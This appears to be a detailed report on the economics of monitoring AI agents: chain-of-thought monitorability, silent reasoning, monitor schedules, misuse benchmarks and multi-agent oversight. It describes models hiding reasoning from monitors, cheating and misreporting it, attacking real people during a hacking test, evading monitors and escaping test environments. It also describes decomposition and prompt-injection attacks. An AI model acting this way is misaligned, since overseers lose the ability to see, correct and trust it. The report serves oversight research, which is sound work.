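### What each answer means for the monitor's price

The required pace of improvement determines how quickly the monitor's price falls. Suppose that a developer starts with a monitor as capable as its policy model, at a ratio of 22%, and that the frontier price stays flat. If the monitor has to match a fraction *s* of the policy model's progress, the ratio after *t* years is:

**Ratio = 22% ÷ (yearly fall in the fixed-capability price)^((1 − s) × t)**

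With a fivefold yearly fall, this gives:

| Share of the policy model's progress the monitor must match | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Half | 22% | 9.8% | 4.4% |
| Four fifths | 22% | 15.9% | 11.6% |
| All | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Even a monitor that has to match half of the policy model's progress gets about 2.2 times cheaper each year. If the monitor has to match all of that progress, its price follows the frontier price. If monitors have to improve faster than agents, as the slopes in Backdoor Code imply, eventually no good enough monitor will be available at any price. The developer would then have to pay for more reasoning and more monitors, use weaker agents, or accept that it will catch less.

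Developers will probably need more than one kind of monitor. Suppose a small monitor checks all the agents' work for forbidden actions, at 4.4% of the cost of generating it, and a frontier monitor examines a tenth of the work for subtler problems, adding 2.2 percentage points for a total of 6.6%. If the small monitor's price falls fivefold a year while the frontier price stays flat, the total drops to 3.1% after one year and 2.4% after two. It can't fall below 2.2% unless the frontier monitor gets cheaper relative to the agents or examines less of their work.

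## What happens to the cost if models stop writing out their reasoning?

If models stop writing out their reasoning, catching as much misbehaviour as before will probably cost more, and some kinds may become impossible to catch at any reasonable price. Monitoring may still look cheaper because monitors will have less to read.

### Why readable reasoning keeps checks cheap

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old records. If it first writes that the user asked for more disk space and that the files are duplicates, a monitor can quickly check both claims. If the agent writes nothing, the monitor has to work out what the folder held, whether anyone needed it and what the user wanted. It may have to open other files, rerun the agent from the same point or ask a person, all of which cost more than reading a sentence.

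METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that monitors' catch rate rose by more than 50 percentage points when they could read GPT-5's reasoning. The gain was far smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so how much the reasoning helps depends heavily on which model writes it.

In the report's first worked example, an agent writes 100,000 tokens for $2.50 and a monitor reads them for $0.55, or 22% of the cost of generating them. If 80,000 of those tokens are reasoning, reading them accounts for $0.40 of the $0.55, or 16 of the 22 percentage points. But the reasoning may also contain most of the useful evidence.

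### Signs that the reasoning is becoming less informative

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before their release. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the available evidence. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated.

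One of AISI's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the models took.

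*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by a separate group, tested Astra on a wider set of tasks. It estimates that the length of task Astra has a 50% chance of completing without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour of human work, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra got nearly everything right on many of the tests. Leaving those tests out gave an estimate of 9.2 minutes, which the group thinks is probably too low. Before Astra, the same group had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, so even its lowest estimate puts Astra more than a year ahead of that prediction.

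These tests show what models can do without writing out their reasoning, not what they usually do. An agent that can solve a 40-minute problem this way may still write out its reasoning on a job that would take a person two days. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, that result covers only models following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

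There is also some evidence from more ordinary use. The Stack reported in September that AISI had reviewed Astra and found its raw reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. Customers may see less of the reasoning than AISI did. In long simulated hacking tasks, OpenAI's public interface left out up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that outside users rely on. A company that pays for its own monitor might therefore have to judge much of an agent's work by the agent's actions alone, even where OpenAI's internal monitors can read the reasoning.

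The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the time that it was too early to call this a trend. By December, Google DeepMind had also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions.

### Why better models may write less

OpenAI researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) bases this expectation on two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they control what they write in one. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, also reason better without a chain of thought. Developers want lower perplexity because it makes models more capable in general, so silent reasoning improves as a side effect. Reinforcement learning and training on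 text written by other models can increase models' control over what they write in the chain of thought. A year earlier, OpenAI had found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs did little harm to monitorability.

A model's design can also let it think more without writing more. With recurrent depth, a model sends its internal activity through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's release, notes that the model uses a small amount of recurrent depth and that OpenAI believes the damage so far is minimal.

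In *Loss of Oversight*, AISI's broader look at these risks in May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Several would affect costs directly. If agents stored their memories as lists of numbers instead of text, a monitor could no longer read the notes they pass from one session to the next. If models kept learning between sessions, developers might have to keep retesting and retraining their probes. If models recognise tests and change their behaviour, developers will have to pay for more realistic ones.

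The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal activity will replace today's models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that such a change would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so they might not notice some of the loss.

### How the ratio could fall as monitoring gets worse

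Suppose the agent in the worked example stops writing its 80,000 tokens of reasoning and does the same thinking internally. It then writes only 20,000 tokens, but each takes five times as much computing, so the job still costs $2.50. The monitor's prices stay the same.

| What the monitor does | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads reasoning and actions, writes a short verdict | 100,000 | 2,000 | $0.55 | 22% |
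| Reads actions only, writes a short verdict | 20,000 | 2,000 | $0.15 | 6% |
| Reads actions only, spends the savings on its own reasoning | 20,000 | 18,000 | $0.55 | 22% |
| Reads actions only, reasons at great length | 20,000 | 100,000 | $2.60 | 104% |

The ratio drops from 22% to 6% when models stop writing out their reasoning, but the monitor also loses its best evidence. A developer that saw only the ratio might wrongly conclude that its monitoring had become far more efficient.

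The developer could get back to 22% by letting the monitor write nine times as much. This might not make up for the missing reasoning, because OpenAI found in experiments that extra thinking helps monitors less when they can't read the chain of thought. The last row may therefore be closer to the cost of equally good oversight, if such oversight is possible.

Silent reasoning could also make the agent cheaper. If each token cost the same as before, the agent's 20,000 tokens would cost $0.50, and the $0.15 check would cost 30% as much as the agent. The same check could therefore cost 6% or 30% as much as the agent, depending on what silent reasoning costs.

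### The monitorability tax

A developer may be able to keep the reasoning readable by paying more to generate it. OpenAI tested this with a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about 100. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding problems, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. Larger models do more computation per token, so they have more opportunity to reason without writing it out.

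OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a large model run at low effort, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more inference computing in total, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A developer who chooses the smaller model also gives up some capability, because spending the same extra computing on the large model would produce a slightly more capable but less monitorable system.

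The experiment has limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The capability tests resembled the training problems, so a small model might not keep up on less familiar work. OpenAI also didn't count the extra time that longer reasoning takes.

Made-up token counts can illustrate how the tax could affect the ratio. A large model costs $25 per million output tokens and finishes a task in 20,000 tokens. A smaller one costs $10 per million and needs 150,000. The developer can monitor either model with the frontier monitor from the worked example or, if the reasoning is clear enough, with the small monitor, which costs a fifth as much per token. Both monitors write 2,000 tokens.

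| Policy model | Monitor | Generation | Monitoring | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, little reasoning | Frontier | $0.50 | $0.15 | 30% | $0.65 |
| Smaller, long reasoning | Frontier | $1.50 | $0.80 | 53% | $2.30 |
| Smaller, long reasoning | Small | $1.50 | $0.16 | 11% | $1.66 |

From the first row to the last, the ratio of monitoring cost to generation cost falls by almost two thirds, but the total cost rises more than two and a half times, because generation costs a dollar more and monitoring one cent more. If the developer keeps the frontier monitor, as in the middle row, the ratio rises because the monitor has to read much more text from a cheaper model.

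A developer that pays the tax should therefore count it as a safety cost:

**Safety overhead = (monitoring cost + extra generation cost) ÷ generation cost without the tax**

This gives 30% for the first row and 232% for the last. The real tax could be much smaller, but the monitoring ratio excludes it whatever its size.

Competition discourages developers from accepting the tax, since one that does so alone will have a slower or more expensive product than its rivals. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. He also co-wrote a 2025 paper recommending that developers evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

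### Asking questions only when needed

A developer can question an agent after it has finished a task instead of paying for longer reasoning on every task. OpenAI kept the original request, reasoning and answer in the model's context and asked questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors that read the model's reasoning about these questions did better, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. Repeating the question helped further.

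In the worked example, one follow-up would cost $0.61, about 24% of the cost of the original work. The agent would have to reread its 100,000 tokens for $0.50 and might write another 2,000 for $0.05. The monitor could read the new text and give a verdict for $0.06. Following up on 5% of runs would add only 1.2 percentage points to the ratio. The cost could be lower if the developer had stored the agent's processed text.

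OpenAI called these results preliminary. The monitors also improved less when they saw the model's answers to the follow-up questions without its reasoning, so the method may lose much of its value if models stop writing out their reasoning in follow-ups too.

Models' answers about their own behaviour can also mislead. When AISI questioned models that had cheated on tasks, the models often described the cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

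### Training models to be easier to monitor

Developers can also try to train models to put more useful information in their reasoning. In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that helps predict what they do next. During training, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns this reward:

**Reward = [log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that answer after each sampled piece of reasoning)] ÷ length of the answer**

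The reward is high when an answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other sampled reasoning. It is zero when the answer is equally likely after any of the samples, because the reasoning then contains no information about the answer. Anwar and colleagues focused the training on the least informative reasoning. They also limited how much the model could change which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, to make it less likely to develop a private code. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model gets no direct practice at satisfying a particular monitor.

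The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, which saves money but can remove steps that a monitor needs. The average rating of its reasoning for completeness and clarity, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond's science questions. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the savings.

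To see what this might cost, suppose brief reasoning cuts the agent's output in the worked example from 100,000 tokens to 60,000. If the developer gives back about a fifth of that saving, the agent will write roughly 68,000 tokens:

| | Generation | Monitoring | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | $2.50 | $0.55 | 22% | $3.05 |
| Brief reasoning | $1.50 | $0.35 | 23% | $1.85 |
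| Brief reasoning after the new training | $1.70 | $0.39 | 23% | $2.09 |

The total cost is about 13% higher than with brief reasoning alone, but still almost a third below the original. The ratio between agent and monitor costs barely changes because both rise together. The added cost looks worthwhile, although the brief reasoning was already fairly readable.

Anwar and colleagues also tried a harder case, a small model whose reasoning no longer revealed when it was cheating on programming tasks. The new training raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, which still left most of it undetected. The monitor's false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the model was trained only to write more, the monitor caught just 3.9% of the cheating, so the improvement came mostly from what the model wrote rather than how much.

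### When written reasoning leaves something out

Some researchers have argued that a chain of thought becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach its answer, because the model then can't make up an explanation for something it has already decided. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions.

They gave small open models difficult medical cases with and without particular details, such as the patient's sex. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. The minimum share of correct answers that a detail influenced is:

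**Minimum share influenced = (success rate with the detail − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the detail**

If a model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it, sex must have influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. In the study, sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers that needed reasoning, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

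The tasks were harmless, so the study doesn't show that a model could plan a complicated theft without writing about it. Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes monitorable when the behaviour takes many consecutive steps of thought. A patient's sex can affect a diagnosis without those steps, and a bias towards careless work might affect code in the same way. Paying for longer reasoning may therefore help a monitor catch elaborate plans but do little to reveal simple biases. As models do more without writing, fewer plans will need written reasoning.

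Even reasoning that mentions the important facts can get them wrong. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. A monitor would have to check those reasons against the facts. If this checking made a frontier monitor write ten times as much, the ratio in the worked example would rise from 22% to 40%.

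### What could replace readable reasoning

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. They have several possible substitutes, but researchers know much more about what some of them cost than about how well they would work without readable reasoning.

Monitoring only actions is the cheapest option that needs no new technology, at 6% in the earlier example. Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight* (2026) describes it as a minimum level of oversight that works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. It isn't enough by itself because a subtle, deliberate flaw in a program may look like an ordinary mistake. Developers can add controls that block suspicious actions, undo them or make the agent try again. Retrying 5% of an agent's work would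 add about 12 cents to a $2.50 run. This would count as generation spending, so the monitoring ratio would again leave out part of the cost of oversight. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such controls would be enough to prevent harm.

Activation probes cost almost nothing to run and don't need written reasoning, and in some simulated tests they have caught more sabotage than monitors that read text. But developers often get the training labels for probes from language models that read agents' work. If the reasoning disappears, those labels may become less accurate, or developers may have to pay for more thorough investigations to produce them. AISI considers methods that examine a model's internal activity promising but not yet mature enough to compensate for losses elsewhere. More advanced methods for working out what a model is computing are still experimental, and their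 cost at the scale of a large developer's daily work is unknown.

A developer could also train models to report their own misbehaviour. It would pay for the training once. In the worked example, a 2,000-token confession after each run would then add five cents, or 2%, to the cost of generation, and the monitor would cost about a cent more to read it. Most such training is at an early stage, though many of the experts thought it could become central to oversight with enough work. They disagreed about whether a model that learned to be honest in training would stay honest in real use, so a developer would still need to pay for other checks to verify the confessions.

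## Do longer agent runs make monitoring relatively more expensive?

Longer runs can raise or lower the monitoring ratio, depending on how often the monitor runs and how much of the history it rereads. In the example below, a monitor that reads the record of a 100-step run once, at the end, costs 10% as much as the agent. If it rereads the whole history after every step, it costs 60%. In a run ten times as long, reading once costs 2% and rereading after every step costs 93%.

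### How fast the volume of work is growing

By May 2026, Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that, according to its *I/O 2026* (2026). Monthly volume therefore grew about 49-fold in the first year and 7-fold in the second.

Traffic from developers who connect their own software to Google's models has also grown quickly. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports nearly 32 billion a year later, after increases of more than a third every quarter. At its 2025 conference, OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute for its own developer platform, close to Google's figure at the time.

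These totals combine agents with chatbots, search and other products, so it is unclear how much of the growth comes from agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more specific data on the company's own researchers. It reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the humans' working time. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. More researchers are also running four or more agents at once, counting the subagents their agents start.

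*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for every human day, but OpenAI measured the agents' running time, not their output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once.

Volume alone doesn't change the monitoring ratio. If a developer's volume grew about 4.6-fold, as Google's developer traffic did, its agent and monitoring bills would both grow 4.6-fold. The ratio changes only if prices shift, the work changes, as when runs get longer, or the developer checks it differently.

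### The formula for a monitor's cost

Written out for a single run, the cost formula in the October 2026 misuse-monitoring benchmark by Pramod and colleagues is:

**Cost = input price × Σ(tokens read at each check) + output price × N × Σ(tokens written at each check)**

Σ sums the tokens over all the checks. The number of tokens read at each check depends on the monitor's "view", which might be only the agent's latest message or everything so far. The number of checks depends on its "cadence", such as once per message or once per run. The tokens written are the monitor's explanation and its score. *N* is the number of verdicts the monitor averages at each check, and the formula assumes that the monitor reads its input only once for all of them.

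A monitor that reads only the latest message reads each token once, so the amount it reads grows in proportion to the length of the run. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every message reads about four times as much when the run is twice as long. Pramod and colleagues note that the difference is smaller in practice, because many monitors skip some messages and real messages vary in length.

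The formula has only one input price, but providers often charge much less for cached input, which is text that a model has already processed and can reuse. Agents and monitors that reread long histories depend heavily on this discount, so the reading cost needs two parts:

**Reading cost = new tokens × input price + reread tokens × cached input price**

### An agent that takes 100 steps

Suppose a model costs $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million cached input tokens. An agent using it takes 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each one. Those 100,000 output tokens cost $2.50. Before each step, the agent also rereads everything it has written so far, which adds up to 4.95 million cached tokens and costs about $2.48. The total is about $4.98.

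The same model then monitors the agent. This table ignores the cost of writing verdicts:

| What the monitor reads | New tokens | Reread tokens | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, once at the end | 100,000 | 0 | $0.50 | 10% |
| Only the newest step, after every step | 100,000 | 0 | $0.50 | 10% |
| Everything so far, every 10 steps | 100,000 | 450,000 | $0.73 | 15% |
| Everything so far, after every step | 100,000 | 4,950,000 | $2.98 | 60% |

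In the earlier one-pass example, having a monitor read the same amount of text once cost about 20% as much as the work itself. The ratio is only 10% here because the agent's rereading nearly doubles the cost of the work.

Checking often costs little if the monitor reads only what is new, because most of the cost of checking every step comes from rereading the history. A monitor at a fifth of the larger model's price could reread everything after every step for $0.60, or 12%, which is slightly more than the larger model would cost to read the record once. A developer can therefore choose between frequent checks by a weaker monitor and a single check by a stronger one for about the same price.

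Without caching, a monitor that checked every step would read 5.05 million tokens at full price. This would cost $25.25, about five times as much as the agent. If the agent lost the caching discount too, it would cost $27.25, and the monitor would cost 93% as much. The monitor is more likely to lose the discount while the agent keeps it, because cached text may expire between the monitor's checks. If this happened before every check on the 10-step schedule, the monitor would read 550,000 tokens at full price. This would cost $2.75, which is 55% of the agent's cost and nearly as much as checking every step with caching.

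Frequent checks also increase the cost of verdicts. If each verdict were 100 tokens long, a single verdict at the end of the run would cost $0.0025, while one at each of 100 steps would cost $0.25 in total and add five percentage points to the ratio. Averaging five verdicts at every step would add 25 points.

The agent in this example writes 100,000 tokens but processes 5.05 million, counting its rereading. If a provider's token totals include reread text, a shift towards longer runs could make those totals grow much faster than the amount of new text that needs checking.

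### What happens as runs get longer

How a longer run changes monitoring's share of the total cost depends on how often the monitor rereads the agent's history. The agent's cost per step rises as its history grows, because it has more to reread. A monitor that reads everything once costs the same per step, so its share of the total falls. But if the monitor rereads the history as often as the agent does, rereading eventually makes up most of both costs, and they converge.

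| Steps | Agent's cost | Monitor reads once at the end | Every 10 steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.27 | 18% | 18% | 27% |
| 100 | $4.98 | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| 1,000 | $274.75 | 1.8% | 11% | 93% |

In very long runs, the ratio approaches the number of times the monitor rereads the history divided by the number of times the agent does. That is 100% for a monitor that checks every step and 10% for one that checks every tenth step. So checking every tenth step gets relatively cheaper as runs lengthen, even though the monitor rereads more each time.

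The last row probably overstates both costs, since agents usually condense a long history rather than reread a million tokens before every step. If the agent and the monitor each keep at most 100,000 tokens of history, then once they reach that limit, each agent step costs 7.5 cents and the ratio stops changing with the length of the run. The ratio is then about 7% if the monitor reads each new step once, 13% if it checks the history every 10 steps, and 73% if it checks the history every step. The monitor also has to read whatever the agent drops when it condenses its history. OpenAI's internal monitor failed to do this for a time.

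### Does rereading the history catch more?

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful request into parts that look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for instance in an email the agent opens. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including harmless ones for comparison.

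It tests both whether and when a monitor raises an alarm. Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. An alarm counts as timely only if the monitor's first flag falls inside this window.

These results show the share of attacks that each of four monitors caught, and the share it caught in time, while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts. All four monitors ran on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a fairly small open model from Google. Pramod and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold for each result separately.

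| Monitor | Decomposition: caught | In time | Injection: caught | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and judges only the agent's latest message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Reads everything, judges the intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | – |
| Picks out quotations from the history, then judges them | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

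Reading the history cut the share of missed decomposition attacks from 22% to 6%. In the 100-step example, it would cost about six times as much as reading only each new step. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much damage the additional attacks it catches would otherwise do.

What the monitor looks for can matter more than how much it reads. The two monitors in the middle rows read the same history, so they cost roughly the same. But the one that judged the intent of the tasks failed on injections, because it reacted to malicious instructions whether or not the agent obeyed them, and the harmless transcripts in that test contained such instructions too.

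The evidence that rereading helps a monitor catch decomposition attacks in time is weaker than the evidence that it helps catch more of them. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds in advance on separate harmless transcripts, the share of attacks that Gemma monitors caught in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average. In this stricter test, Gemma monitors caught 33% of attacks in time when they read only the latest message, and 26% when they read everything and judged the latest action. The order was reversed with Qwen3.6 27B, the other main monitor model.

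A smaller monitor can save money with little loss in detection for some attacks, but not for others. Pramod and colleagues ran the action-judging monitor on Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. The 2-billion-parameter model caught 47% of decomposition attacks in time, compared with 52% for the 27-billion-parameter model. For injections, the rates were 26% and 94%.

Pramod and colleagues compared four families of prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that longer reasoning before each score brought little or no benefit. On Gemma, reasoning used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens and improved the separation of harmful from harmless transcripts by 0.013 to 0.036, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3.6, it used 38 to 113 times as many tokens and made the separation slightly worse in every family. In one case, output rose from 235 to 23,573 tokens per transcript.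 At the example's prices, that would raise the cost of output from less than a cent to 59 cents, which is more than it costs to read the 100-step record once.

This conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's finding that reasoning models monitor better when they think for longer. The benchmark's monitors were mostly small models prompted to reason, and they were looking for misuse by outsiders, so the results may not apply to longer reasoning by a frontier monitor investigating a deceptive agent.

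The benchmark is also limited because a single Gemma model wrote the agents' replies and simulated the tools, and most of the attackers did not adapt to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues contrast their results with those of SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent itself tries to evade the monitor. At a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten attempts. More frequent checks of the same kind would probably do little against such attacks.

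### Checking before or after an action

A check at the end of the run is cheaper because the monitor can read the whole record once. The half-price rate for work that can wait would also lower the ratio in the 100-step example from 10% to 5%. But a check at the end can't prevent anything the agent has already done. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't retrieve data that the agent has sent to a thief.

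One of the benchmark's transcripts, with 72 messages numbered 0 to 71, shows how much the timing of a check can matter. A user gets an agent to draft an email asking a company's employees for their passwords. The agent starts working on sending it at message 25 and sends the first email at message 32. It then collects the replies, logs in and, at message 68, sends the stolen data to the attacker. A check at message 30 could prevent the first email. A check at message 40 would be too late for that, but could still keep the stolen data from reaching the attacker. A check at the end could only discover the theft.

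Decomposition attacks had a median harm window of 10 messages, compared with two for injections. A monitor that checked every tenth message would check once during a 10-message window, but would check during a two-message window only about a fifth of the time. So a schedule that avoids most of the rereading may work against slow attacks but miss most fast ones.

Monitors can also flag harm too early. In the decomposition tests, the first flag came late in at most 3% of harmful transcripts, and almost all the badly timed flags came before the window opened. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the password email, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. An early flag is useful if it triggers a closer look, but it can be disruptive if it automatically stops the agent.

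When OpenAI's monitor for long runs pauses an agent, it prompts the user to take a look, and the user can let the agent continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. The agent does no useful work while it waits for a person, and token prices don't account for this delay. A false alarm after the run has finished doesn't cause such a delay.

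A developer could require approval only for risky actions. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of its Auto-review feature, about 7% of actions needed a review. Suppose the monitor in the 100-step example checks seven evenly spaced steps before they take effect, reading everything so far each time, and then reads the remainder at the end. Monitoring would then cost about $0.70, or 14%, compared with 60% for checking every step. The saving depends on a cheap and reliable rule for recognising risky actions. Such a rule could easily miss the credential that one of OpenAI's agents split into two harmless-looking fragments.

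In reinforcement learning, a check that finishes after the run ends can still prevent some of the harm. If it finishes before the developer updates the model, the developer can discard a bad run so that the model doesn't learn from it. But the check would come too late to stop the agent from breaking out of its test environment during the run.

### Teams of agents

When agents work in teams, each transcript may look harmless by itself. Pramod and colleagues describe an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and giving one to each subagent. A monitor that reads the subagents' transcripts separately then has the same problem as one that reads a single agent's messages one by one. If the developer controls all the agents, the monitor can merge their transcripts in chronological order.

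Suppose ten agents each do the work in the 100-step example, at a total cost of $49.75. Together, they write a million tokens.

| How the monitor reads | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Each transcript separately, once at the end | $5.00 | 10% |
| All the transcripts together, once at the end | $5.00 | 10% |
| All the transcripts together, whenever every agent has taken another step | $29.75 | 60% |
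| All the transcripts together, after each individual step | $254.75 | 512% |

Reading the transcripts together costs no more than reading them separately if the monitor does it once. Messages between agents would add a little, because each appears in both the sender's transcript and the receiver's. The ratio rises sharply if the monitor checks each action against the whole team's history, because each agent rereads only its own transcript while the monitor rereads all ten. With 20 agents instead of ten, the ratio would roughly double.

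A cheaper option is to watch the orchestrator closely, since its transcript contains every request it sends. If an orchestrator in the example also took 100 steps, checking each step with full history and reading each subagent's transcript once at the end would cost $7.98, or about 15% of the cost of all 11 agents. However, the monitor could be too late to stop a subagent that misbehaved on its own initiative.

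Agents can also coordinate without an orchestrator. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in left file fragments on a message board, which a monitor would have had to read along with the transcripts. Separately, OpenAI's agents spent two months posting on a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A monitor that retains nothing between runs could miss a pattern that develops over months. Pramod and colleagues cite a system called Meerkat that searches many transcripts at once for such patterns, but their benchmark doesn't test for patterns across transcripts.

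### What summaries and memory save

A monitor can avoid rereading the history by keeping notes. Suppose the monitor in the 100-step example writes 100 tokens of notes after each step and reads only its notes and the newest step at each check. Reading the new steps costs $0.50, writing the notes costs $0.25, and rereading them costs $0.25. The total is $1.00, or 20%, which is a third of the cost of rereading the full history.

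Notes don't always save money, because an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached input token at these prices. Writing a 2,000-token summary costs five cents, the same as rereading 100,000 cached tokens. If the monitor rewrote such a summary after every step, the writing alone would cost $5.00, which is more than the agent costs. Adding short notes is cheaper. Summaries make more sense when the history is very long or the cached text has expired.

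The monitor's notes may also omit something that matters later. If they leave out the first fragment of a split credential because it looked like random text, the second fragment will look harmless too. Showing the monitor more of the history may not be enough to solve this. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task across several code submissions. Monitors that saw more of the history still missed it, but one that kept track of suspicious signs as they accumulated caught it.

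Summaries can also create false alarms. In one design that Pramod and colleagues tried, one part of the monitor summarised the untrusted text and another gave the verdict. This monitor gave the highest possible suspicion score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts in the decomposition tests, apparently because the summary biased the verdict towards suspicion. The monitor that used exact quotations avoided this problem and had the best timing on Gemma, but it still had to read the whole history to choose the quotations, so it did not reduce the amount of reading.

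A developer could keep the full record and have the monitor return to it when the monitor's notes look suspicious. One full reading at the normal input price would add $0.50 to the $1.00 spent on notes. The ratio would then be 30%, still half of what it would be if the monitor reread the whole history at every step.

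## Will new chips make reading or writing cheaper?

New chips could move the monitoring ratio either way, because monitors mostly read, policy models mostly write, and reading and writing are limited by different parts of a chip. By late 2026, the main specialised hardware makes writing faster but not clearly cheaper, and the best-known chip for reading may never ship. Over the next couple of years, specialised hardware will probably change the ratio by a factor of two or so at most, whereas a developer can change it by a factor of 4 to 80 by choosing a different monitor.

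### Why writing takes longer than reading

When a model reads, in a phase called prefill, the chip loads the model's parameters from memory and uses them on thousands of tokens at once, so reading speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. During prefill, the model also builds a key-value cache, a record of the text so far that it uses when writing.

In writing, or decode, the chip has to load the parameters and the record again for each new token, so its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move out of memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI chips, uses a standard formula for the limit:

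**Highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte loaded)**

NVIDIA's Rubin, a general-purpose AI chip, can do about 33.3 quadrillion operations a second, according to The Decoder. StorageReview lists its memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second. Rubin therefore has to do about 1,500 operations with each byte it loads to keep its arithmetic units busy. If each parameter takes half a byte and the model does two operations with it, writing one reply at a time involves only four operations per byte, so Rubin would run at about 0.3% of its top speed.

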